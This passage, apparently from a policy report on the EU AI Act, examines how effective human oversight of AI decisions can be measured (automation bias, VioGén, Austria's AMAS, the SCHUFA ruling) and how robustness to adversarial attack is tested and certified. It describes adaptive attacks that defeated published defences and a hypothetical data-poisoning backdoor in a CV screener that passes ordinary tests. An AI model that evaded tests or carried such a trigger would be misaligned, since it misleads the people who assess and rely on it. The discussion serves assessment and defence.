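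Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the duty to address automation bias falls on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer, or at least on both. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but psychologists also attribute the bias to tiredness, workload, poor training and a lack of accountability, which the deployer largely controls. Laux and Ruschemeier think a matching duty for deployers can plausibly be read into Article 26(2), though that article doesn't mention the bias.

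They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification, which a sentence in the manual could satisfy. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They argue that a provider that never finds out whether its measures made anyone aware has not complied. This interpretation is sensible, but courts have not had a chance to confirm it because the duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply.

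Proving a breach would be difficult. A single bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, because anyone can make a mistake. Re-creating the working conditions in an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect experts to testify from records instead, such as time stamps showing that an overseer approved cases too quickly to have read them.

Even an expert needs to know what the right decision would have been to recognise an error. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a provider promises that its hiring tool will select candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and the provider has broken its promise. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer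 could reasonably see no unfairness, and a court applying discrimination law might use a different standard.

The wording also gives providers a reason to encourage too much doubt. A provider worried about Article 14(4)(b) can design its system to make overseers distrust it, and the resulting wrong overrides harm the deployer and the people affected rather than the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a preference for human autonomy, which treats wrongly rejecting a machine's advice as a lesser fault than wrongly following it. If so, a pass mark should give more weight to missed errors than to wrong overrides, but the Act doesn't specify how much more.

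The awareness duty doesn't apply to systems exempted because their listed use poses no significant risk. This exemption can cover a system that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review, but automation bias may still lead people to rely on it. A deployer can also satisfy Article 14 and still have problems under data protection law. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated a score as an automated decision if the final decision depends decisively on it, even when a person formally decides.

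Laux and Ruschemeier would like harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. They describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies are keen to prescribe it, and propose a checklist verified by psychologists as the alternative. Such a checklist would have few well-supported items at present, because the experiments provide little evidence that explanations and warnings help. Those items would include relevant experience and the ability to do the task unaided.

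### What a pass mark could look like

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) takes "effective" oversight to mean human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight: the overseer only takes over when the system fails, she also detects bad outputs, or she and the system together perform better than either alone. The first level is too low for a CV tool, since the tool will usually keep running while it makes mistakes. The third is too high if the law covers only harm from the system, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that many arrangements would fail it.

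A workable criterion in between could require the provider to state in advance how many times worse a missed error is than a wrong override. The arrangement would pass if it produced a lower weighted total of errors than the system alone. With a ratio of five, the 50 errors in the worked example count as 250 without oversight. With the recruiter, the 20 missed errors count as 100 and the 95 wrong overrides as 95, so the total falls to 195 and the arrangement passes. With a ratio of three, the total rises from 150 to 155 and it fails. Two assessors with the same data would agree on the arithmetic, and a bad arrangement could fail, but the result depends on a ratio that no experiment can determine.

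Collecting the data takes a lot of work. To estimate a hit rate of about 0.6 to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, an assessor needs 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1², or about 93 wrong outputs. If one output in 20 is wrong, getting that many takes about 1,850 ordinary cases, or 46 hours of work at 40 CVs an hour. Estimating the rate to within five points takes four times as many cases. Somebody also has to establish independently which outputs were wrong.

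If the recruiter's true hit rate is anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7 and her false-alarm rate stays at 0.1, she passes at any ratio above 3.8 and fails at any ratio below 2.7. The assessor would need the extra precision of a larger sample only if the ratio fell between those figures. With very small samples, d′ can be infinite, as it is for an overseer who catches all five of five planted errors. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, which gives her a hit rate of 0.92.

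Planting errors so that 400 CVs contain 93 shortens the test from 46 hours to ten. But almost a quarter of the outputs are then wrong, and people adjust to that. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the same concern about radiologists, who may unconsciously change their threshold when a reading list contains more cancers than usual. In theory, such a change affects the criterion but not d′. An assessor could therefore measure d′ with planted errors and work out the everyday criterion from how often the overseer overrides in normal work, provided that the overseer is equally attentive in the test and in normal work.

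That proviso is a large one because neither experiment shows what happens to attention after months in the job. Zhou's students worked for about 45 minutes, and half of Benk and Miller's participants finished within 35 minutes. None of the individual experiments above varied the overseer's workload, so a standards body cannot use them to set a maximum number of CVs per hour.

If an oversight arrangement fails the test, the economic research institute ZEW (2023) recommends not relying on human oversight at all. The provider would then have to reduce the risk in some other way. A pass is harder to interpret, because the systems in most of these experiments were wrong in 10% to 30% of cases, and people may be far less watchful with a more accurate system. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an assessor would have to follow about 93,000 ordinary cases to see 93 errors.

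## Whether required human review has worked in practice

Public authorities routinely handle caseloads that large, and several have used scoring systems for years while leaving the final decision to an official. Their experience could show how reviewers' attention changes over months in the job. But the evidence from Poland, Spain and Austria is mostly about rules and rates, and very little of it shows whether officials changed the right cases.

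### Poland's job centres

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) reports that Polish job centres used a computer tool from 2014 to 2019 to measure how employable people were and decide what help they could get. Front-line staff gave every unemployed person a computer-based interview, and the tool then assigned the person one of three profiles. The interview left little room for nuance. For example, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 preset answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.

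Profile I covered 2% of the unemployed, profile II 65% and profile III 33%. People in profile III had less chance of getting help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in that profile.

A clerk took part in every case, but HIIG found that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, add that profiling deprived the unemployed of a right of appeal. Under such rules, even if clerks rarely changed a category, that would be weak evidence that they agreed with the tool. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change.

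A count of changed profiles could also have missed some disagreement. A clerk who thought the tool would assign someone the wrong profile could have chosen a different one of the 22 answers, and the resulting profile would have looked like the tool's own.

In the legal challenge that reached Poland's Constitutional Court, the Human Rights Commissioner mainly objected that parliament should have specified in an act which data the tool could use. That objection would have applied even if the clerks had caught every mistake. The government then scrapped the system, but this is little evidence of how well the clerks reviewed its results.

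### Spain's police

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a man will again attack a woman who has reported him for violence. The score affects how much protection she gets. Officers can raise it, which is meant to protect women whose answers to an ambiguous or badly timed questionnaire made it too low. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes VioGén as likely high-risk under the AI Act, because police use it to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

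The best-known figure about the officers is that they leave the score unchanged 95% of the time. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported it in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) but took it from a work published in 2014, so it may not describe what officers do today.

Eticas also restates the figure as 95% of police officers choosing not to alter the score, which is a different claim. If officers keep 95% of scores, each might raise one in 20, or a few might raise many while the rest change none. The second pattern would be much more worrying, because a woman's protection would depend on who was on duty.

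Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their judgement to the system. This is plausible, but the 95% figure alone doesn't establish it. The effect of workload may be better evidence. An entry in the AI Incident Database on the audit's findings reports that officers raise scores less often when they feel overworked. An officer's workload doesn't reduce the danger a woman is in, so unless busy periods bring in different kinds of cases, some officers must be accepting scores they would have raised on a quieter day.

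The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes a case in Madrid in 2022. The VioGén algorithm rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. The article also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall.

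Hemid's death doesn't by itself prove that the officers should have raised the score, since a woman correctly scored as low risk could still be killed. An inspector would have to ask other experienced officers to assess the risk from what the police knew that night, without telling them what happened afterwards. Outcomes are even less useful for checking scores that officers did raise. If no attack follows, the extra protection may have prevented one, or the woman may never have needed it.

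Outsiders could not make such checks. Eticas asked the Interior Ministry for information in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament helped. It later offered to do a free, confidential audit with access to the system, but the audit never took place.

### Austria's job advisers and the SCHUFA judgment

There is less evidence about what officials did in Austria, but its courts spent five years considering how much the officials' final say mattered. Austria's employment service started developing a tool called AMAS in 2016. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court (the Verwaltungsgerichtshof), AMAS estimated how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a set number of days within a set period. It used data such as age group, gender, education, health and care duties to sort people into groups with high, medium or low prospects.

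Advisers were supposed to treat the result as the starting point for a conversation, and they had the final say on the jobseeker's group. They could add information about motivation, addiction, debt and housing, which AMAS did not take into account. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press report, people in the low group could not get expensive specialised training, though they could still get 90–95% of support measures.

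The service planned to make AMAS compulsory from 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020, the data protection authority prohibited AMAS from that date unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the last word, but considered the guidelines neither binding on the service nor open to outside review. It also thought that some advisers might simply adopt the score, particularly because consultations were getting shorter.

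A federal court overturned the order in December 2020. It relied on the guidelines and staff training, and treated whether advisers would follow the guidelines as a separate question from whether the data processing was lawful. On that view, an employer can establish human review by writing good instructions.

The dispute was partly about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it.

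In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder to escape this rule by adding a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the score to a bank, which decides whether to lend. A German court asked whether calculating the score could itself be the automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that scoring is an automated decision under Article 22 when another organisation "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. It found that all three of the article's conditions were met. "Decision" was broad enough to include the calculation of a probability, the calculation was automated, and it affected the applicant significantly because the bank drew strongly on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in nearly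 all cases.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The test therefore depends on what the human does with the score. An inspector could apply it to a bank by counting how many low-scoring applicants got a loan. She would have to count each range of scores separately, because a bank might review high-scoring applications carefully but reject low-scoring ones on the score alone. But the judgment sets no threshold for "strongly". Refusing nearly all low scorers is enough, but it is unclear whether refusing 70% of them would be.

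The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had waited for the SCHUFA judgment, and set aside the Austrian ruling of 2020 two weeks after it. The court agreed that employment law allowed the service to process the data to assess people's prospects, but held that the advisers' final say did not settle the question under Article 22. Guidelines and training might show that the score was not the only basis for a decision, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had not established what other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them.

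On 1 September 2025, the lower court again ruled for the employment service. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score and always interviewed the jobseeker first. Advisers received an explanation of each result and could ask a colleague to check an implausible one, and AMAS could not overwrite their corrections. The service tracked advisers' changes so that it could step in if they routinely accepted the score. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one.

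Nearly everything on this list is a control. An inspector could easily test the protection against overwriting, but the other items show only how the service intended its advisers to behave. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations, and much of the laboratory evidence agrees. The court replied that there were "no indications" that these advisers would do so.

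That prediction was never tested, because compulsory use never began, and it is now too late to test it. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, losing almost all of an innovation worth about 2.5 million euros. The service's head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out reviving the project.

The authority and the courts thus disagreed repeatedly about the same design. This is partly because SCHUFA changed the law in the meantime, but a test is hard to call verifiable when competent assessors keep disagreeing about its result. *When is a decision automated?* argues more generally that the legal definitions do not cover the range of systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them.

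Article 22 has also helped the people affected get explanations. In a decision published in September 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), cited it among the legal grounds for ordering a full, transparent and understandable explanation within four weeks. An explanation can help with oversight because a person who knows which data went into her score may spot a mistake the reviewer missed.

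Even a clear answer under Article 22 of the GDPR would not show that oversight is effective under Article 14 of the AI Act. An adviser who changed scores at random would have plenty of influence but would do more harm than good. A careful adviser who checks every case and nearly always agrees with the score may seem to have little influence. To find out whether she is deferring to the score, the service could have her record her own assessment before seeing the score in a sample of cases, and count how often she then revises her assessment towards it.

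### Reading an override rate

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to get from a system's records. It depends on three things: the share of outputs that are wrong (p), the share of those that reviewers override (H), and the share of right outputs that they override (F). The override rate is then

r = p × H + (1 − p) × F

One equation can't determine three unknowns. An override rate of 1% could arise in any of these ways:

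| Wrong outputs (p) | Wrong outputs overridden (H) | Right outputs overridden (F) | What the reviewer is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | Catching every error |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | Missing nine errors in ten |
| 20% | 1% | 1% | Overriding at random |

A system that is right 99 times in 100 and has a perfect reviewer can therefore have the same override rate as a poor system whose reviewer barely checks the results, so no threshold for that rate could separate them. Setting a minimum rate would be worse than having none, because staff could meet it by changing a few results at random.

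The override rate becomes informative once somebody has estimated how often the system is wrong. If reviewers override a share r of the system's outputs and a share p are wrong, the reviewers have corrected at most r ÷ p of the errors, even if every override was right. Suppose a fifth of VioGén's scores were too low. Officers who raised 5% of scores would have corrected at most a quarter of those errors. If only 3% of scores were too low, they could have corrected them all.

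Comparing the rate with another system's doesn't solve the problem. *Betting Against the Odds* found that corrections staff in Quebec overrode 4.1% of offenders' risk assessments over three years, which is close to the Spanish figure. But the tools may make errors at quite different rates, so the similarity doesn't show that 4% or 5% is normal for a conscientious reviewer.

In Quebec, 76.5% of overrides raised the offender's risk category. Staff may have been correcting a tool that underestimated risk, or protecting themselves in case someone they had rated as low-risk reoffended. Finding out which would require checking the cases.

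Such a check does not need a huge sample. Suppose an authority makes 10,000 decisions and its staff override 100 of them. An inspector picks 300 of the 9,900 accepted results at random and has experienced staff judge them without seeing the score or the original decision. They find 15 wrong, or 5%, which suggests that about 495 errors got through. Even if all 100 overrides were right, the original reviewers caught only about 17% of the errors. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 11% and 25%, which is still low.

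This assumes that the second group knows the right answer. It will know when a date has been misread, but experts can reasonably disagree about a jobseeker's prospects. The inspector should therefore have two people judge each case separately, and should report how often they agree. If they disagree in 10% of cases, finding that 5% of the accepted results were wrong means much less.

Comparing reviewers takes even less work. If an office assigns cases at random, and over several hundred cases one adviser changes 10% of scores while her colleague changes none, they are almost certainly applying different standards. The comparison can't show which of them is right, but an inspector can use it to decide whose cases to examine first.

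### What else an inspector would need

Baum and Laux point out that a reviewer who watches and chooses not to intervene is still useful, because she would have stopped a bad output. To judge whether she would have, an inspector has to look at the conditions she works in.

Time per case is the easiest of these to check. A very short time can show that an adviser didn't read the file, but a long time is much weaker evidence that she did, since she may have left the file open while doing something else. The inspector should also compare busy weeks with quiet ones, given the reports about overworked Spanish officers.

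Written reasons help if staff must give them whether they accept or change a result, so that the paperwork doesn't discourage overrides. The Austrian rules required advisers to record when a jobseeker disagreed with their assessment, which is useful to the jobseeker but doesn't explain why the adviser accepted the score. A note that mentions debts or housing would be better evidence that the adviser thought independently, because AMAS had no data on either. The same sentence pasted into 500 files would suggest that advisers had not considered each case themselves.

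A reviewer may have a working override function but lack the authority to use it. The inspector should find out whether the reviewer needs a supervisor's permission to override a result and whether she can change results in both directions. The Polish clerks might have done badly on these points even with excellent training.

The consequences of disagreeing with the system are harder to see, because few employers write down that they punish it. An official who wrongly overrides a score has to answer for it personally, while one who accepts a wrong score can blame the system. If Green is right that human oversight provides someone to blame, even this protection may fail when a case becomes public. An inspector could compare the appraisals of staff who override often with those of their colleagues, interview staff without their managers present, and trace what happened to the last 50 overrides.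 If managers reversed most of them without giving good reasons, staff will have learnt not to override scores, and the override rate will stay low however bad the system is.

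## Whether resistance to attack can be measured

Software should be easier to test than the officials who review its results, because a laboratory can attack the same copy of a system thousands of times, whereas officials get tired. Testing is still difficult because an attacker can look for an input that nobody thought to test.

### What a claim has to specify

A claim that an AI system is robust has to specify which aspect of its performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) call these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For deliberate attacks, the claim also needs to state how much the attacker knows and how often the system may fail.

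For a CV tool, a claim with all of these parts could be that, for warehouse jobs, at least 95% of CVs get the same verdict after an outsider who has never used the tool changes up to ten words but not the facts. The claim doesn't cover an applicant who can test 200 versions of her CV on a trial account, which makes her a much stronger attacker.

The choice of performance measure also matters. A filter that picks videos for children should above all keep out harmful ones, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector that catches most thieves. A test that tracked only overall accuracy could miss a drop in the share of harmful videos blocked or thieves caught.

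Most of the research is about classifiers, which assign an input to one of several classes. A classifier f is robust at an input x, within a limit ε (epsilon), if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ of size at most ε

Here x is the list of numbers that make up the input, such as the colour values of a photograph, and δ is a list of changes to them. Researchers usually measure the size of δ in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes 100 colour values by 3 each, the ℓ∞ size is 3 and the ℓ2 size is 30.

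The definition only requires the answer to stay the same when the input changes, so a CV-screening tool that rejected every applicant would be perfectly robust. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every permitted change.

Computing that share exactly is generally intractable, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a widely used public benchmark. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, consists of 3,072 colour values. If an attacker may change each value by up to eight steps in either direction on a scale from 0 to 255, the number of possible altered pictures has about 3,780 digits.

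Testers can still find a range that contains the true figure. Attacks give an upper bound, because a picture classified correctly under one attack may be misclassified under a better one. Mathematical proofs give a lower bound, because a picture without a proof may be safe anyway. Suppose a classifier gets 400 of 1,000 pictures wrong under attack, and a proof covers 350 of the others. Its robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%. It passes if the pass mark is 30% and fails if the mark is 70%. If the mark is 50%, an assessor can't give a verdict until somebody finds a stronger attack or a better proof.

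### Testing by attack

Attacks on image classifiers often rely on the gradient, which indicates how a slight change to each colour value would affect the classifier's error. Some defences scramble the gradient but leave the classifier vulnerable, so standard attacks fail and the classifier looks robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences presented at a leading machine learning conference that year and found that seven relied on this effect.

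Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defences, almost all of which had already been tested this way, and got around every one using well-known techniques. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the thirteenth didn't reply.

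Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. But the developers were experts whose work had passed peer review, and they still overestimated how robust their systems were. A provider's own test report deserves at least as much caution as those published evaluations.

No single attack would have beaten all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one needs careful tuning to its target. They were judging the tools of 2020, but if their conclusion still holds, a system's measured robustness depends partly on who attacks it, and two competent assessors could report different figures. That disagreement is easy to resolve, because anyone can check whether an altered input fools the system, and the lower of two valid robustness figures is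 always closer to the truth.

It is hard to know when to stop looking for attacks. Researchers have identified five warning signs that a defence is only obscuring the gradient that many attacks rely on, and some developers began to assume that a defence without these signs was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that a defence can obscure the gradient without producing any of the signs.

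RobustBench makes results more comparable by using a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. It runs the attacks in turn, each on the pictures for which the earlier ones failed, and flags results that look unreliable. The benchmark excludes classifiers that have no usable gradient, include a random component or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because no standard test works reliably on them. A provider whose product falls into one of these groups would need a test designed for it.

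*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, all trained on attacked pictures to make them more robust. CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000, are standard picture collections like CIFAR-10.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Models | Mean accuracy without attack | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean accuracy lost compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
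| CIFAR-10 | Each value by 8 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 size of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Each value by 8 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | Each value by 4 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The best model in the first row gets 75.3% of pictures right under attack, compared with 66.6% for the leader in 2021. This is real progress, but it still gets a quarter of the pictures wrong, and a better attack could lower its score further. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the collection date from 2024, so the benchmark may not include more recent advances.

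The last column compares each model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the same one. With exact matches only, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points across the four rows. More robust models therefore usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, although Bunzel found that developers rarely report this loss.

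These scores may not predict how well a classifier resists real attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks with a limit of eight steps are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spot almost all the altered pictures. If so, a classifier with a poor score could be safe enough when used with a detector. But Tramèr and colleagues also got around defences that detect altered inputs, so an assessor would have to attack the detector and the classifier together. Croce and colleagues accept that a good score against small changes is necessary for robustness but doesn't establish it, since an attacker may use other kinds of change.

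### Guarantees from random noise

A certificate proves that no change within the limit can alter the answer, which removes the need to search for better attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a certificate for almost any classifier. Their method makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and has the classifier label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. If it leads by a wide margin, a small change to the original input can't change the answer.

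The guaranteed limit, called the certified radius, is

R = (σ/2) × [z(pA) − z(pB)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability for the runner-up. The function z is the same one that converts an overseer's hit rate into d′. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × [1.28 − (−1.28)] ≈ 0.64

No change with an ℓ2 size below 0.64 can alter the answer. Cohen and colleagues measure colour values from 0 to 1, so an attacker within this limit could move one value by about 163 of the 255 steps, or 100 values by about 16 steps each. An attacker who changed all of the roughly 150,000 values in a typical ImageNet picture equally could move each by less than half a step.

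The proof is based on the worst classifier that would fit these probabilities. When an attacker shifts the input, all its noisy copies shift by the same amount. This does most damage if a straight boundary separates the two labels and the shift is directly towards it. The share of copies with the original label then falls to Φ(z(pA) − s/σ), where s is the size of the shift and Φ is the inverse of z. In the example, a shift of 0.3 gives Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%, so the original label is still the most common. At a shift of 0.64 the share is 50%, and beyond that the answer could change. A real classifier may withstand larger shifts, but the two probabilities alone aren't enough to guarantee a larger radius.

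The proof does not depend on the size of the network or on what the attacker knows, so the certificate holds even against someone with a complete copy of the system. Attack testing leaves open the part of the threat model that concerns the attacker's knowledge.

Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and accepted a 0.1% risk that a certificate was wrong. If 90,000 of the copies got the same label, the tester could be 99.9% confident that pA was at least 0.897, which reduces the radius slightly to 0.63. If the tester used 1,000 copies and 900 got the same label, the radius would be roughly 0.55.

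When the vote is too close, the system gives no answer. An attacker who can't change the result may still be able to make the system abstain, even within the certified radius. That might be acceptable for a CV-screening tool, which could send the application to a recruiter, but a surgical robot may need an answer at once.

The certified results of 2019 were modest. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which also reduces accuracy when there is no attack, from 67% at 0.5 to 57% at 1.0 and 44% at 3.0. Certifying a single picture took 110 seconds because the system had to classify 100,000 noisy copies of it. By 2022, a team that included Carlini and Tramèr had raised the certified figure at 0.5 to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

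### Verifying the model itself

Formal verification analyses the model's own arithmetic, so it doesn't need random noise. This is easy for a simple scoring formula. Suppose a bank approves a loan when 3 × income + 4 × savings − 5 is above zero, with both inputs on a standard scale. An applicant with 0.5 on each scores −1.5. Dividing the shortfall of 1.5 by √(3² + 4²), which is 5, gives the exact distance to approval, 0.3. No combination of changes with an ℓ2 size below 0.3 would get her the loan, but raising her income by slightly more than 0.18 and her savings by slightly more than 0.24 would.

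Neural networks are much harder to verify. Many consist of units that pass on a positive number but output zero for a negative one. The permitted change to the input can switch some units from one behaviour to the other, and an exact method has to account for every possible combination. Fifty such units have more than a million billion combinations, though good solvers can rule out many at once. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and networks of that size had to be trained in a way that limited their abilities.

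Other methods are faster but less precise. They calculate a range of possible values for each layer of the network and check whether the final range allows a different answer. The ranges are often too wide. For example, x − x is always zero, but if x is between 0.4 and 0.6, a method that treats the two terms separately finds only that the result lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a robust network.

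ISO/IEC 24029-2, the international standard for this work, lists three possible outcomes: a mathematical proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result (ISO, 2023). An assessor can treat a proof as a pass and a counterexample as a fail. An assessor learns little about the system from an inconclusive result, and a provider shouldn't count it as a pass just because nobody found a counterexample.

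### Attacks and changes outside the limit

A certificate can be mathematically correct and still mislead. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that made changes larger than the certified limit but still hard for people to see. The system misclassified the altered picture and issued a certificate for the wrong answer. The certificate was accurate in a sense, since small further changes would not have altered that answer.

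The shape of the limit matters as well as its size. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left leaves it looking the same, but can change most of its colour values, with a total change far above 0.64. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify limits of other shapes and negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

For text, the distance between two versions is an even poorer guide to whether their meaning differs. Adding the word "not" to a CV can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a CV can be completely rewritten without changing any facts. The provider of a CV tool therefore has to decide which changes should not affect the tool's verdict before anyone can attack the tool or certify it.

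Both methods also test only the finished model. Suppose someone slips CVs containing an odd phrase into the training data, all marked as excellent candidates. The tool could do well in every test with ordinary CVs and slightly altered ones, and still recommend anyone who uses the phrase. These tests would also miss an attack that extracts private training data, because it doesn't need to change any verdict. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in Article 15 and classifies six as concerning risks specific to AI. These risks include poisoned data, poisoned models, feedback loops and attacks on confidentiality, none of which robust accuracy measures.

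A certified radius also does not show how well a system performs when conditions change without an attacker. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published tests of medical image classifiers. One classifier looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured how well their classifier separated sick patients from healthy ones, before and after the attacks or the switch to American X-rays, but neither result shows how that classifier would have done in the other test.

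### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series measures

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers both deliberate attacks and changed conditions, but only for neural networks. Part 1 is an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Its European version, CEN-CENELEC's *ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021* (2023), is a technical report that provides background, so a system can't fail it. Part 2 is the standard on formal methods.

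Part 3, on statistical methods, would be the most useful to an assessor of a large network. The December 2025 draft (ISO, 2025) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no test could confirm. It then divides this aim into properties that testers can measure. In-domain robustness concerns unusual inputs within the system's intended use, and out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs beyond it. For software that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, speech with background noise is in-domain and Austrian German is out-of-domain. The draft classes resistance to adversarial examples as in-domain robustness.

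The simplest measure is the drop in performance. If a CV tool sorts 92% of ordinary CVs correctly but only 87% of CVs with typing errors, the drop is five percentage points. Testers can also count how often a particular change, such as swapping two neighbouring letters, alters the output, or estimate the probability of a failure too rare to appear in an ordinary test set. The draft also includes two more technical measures, but recommends them only for comparing models.

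For the first three methods, the provider must set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in light of the system's use and good practice. ISO suggests no values. The same CV tool would pass if its provider tolerates a drop of six points but fail if the provider tolerates only four. A provider that sets no threshold at the outset must set one during development, in light of the system's baseline performance. Waiting for the baseline is sensible engineering, but it also makes it easier to choose a threshold that the system will meet.

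Other parts of the draft are stricter. The provider must test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Once the system is in use, the provider must regularly repeat the assessment on representative data, with the same thresholds. Repeated assessments would catch some changes in conditions that a single test before sale would miss.

The two-sentence clause on deliberate attacks names some attack methods and proposes measuring how often the system misclassifies inputs when an attacker can change them by up to a fixed amount. It doesn't set that amount or require an attack designed for the particular system. A defence like the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues defeated could do well on such a test.

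ISO also allows a system to achieve robustness by detecting unusual inputs and handing control to an operator. The test may then measure only how well the system detects those inputs, not whether the operator makes a better decision. The experiments with overseers give little reason to assume that the operator will.

Shortly before this draft appeared, Tamponi and colleagues doubted that Part 3 could be specific enough for every use. The missing thresholds support their doubt. They warn that general standards leave too much room for arbitrary choices and "superficial compliance", and propose adding standards for particular fields, supported by a regularly updated collection of tests. For CV tools, such a standard could list typing errors, unusual layouts, foreign qualifications and hidden text. Two assessors would then at least test the same things, though somebody would still have to decide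 how many failures to tolerate.

### What Article 15 adds

Legal scholars differ on whether "robustness" in Article 15 covers deliberate attacks. Nolte and colleagues place such attacks under cybersecurity, in Article 15(5). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness in this context as a system's ability to keep working as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to get around its safeguards. The article deals with faults and attacks in separate paragraphs, which favours Nolte and colleagues' reading.

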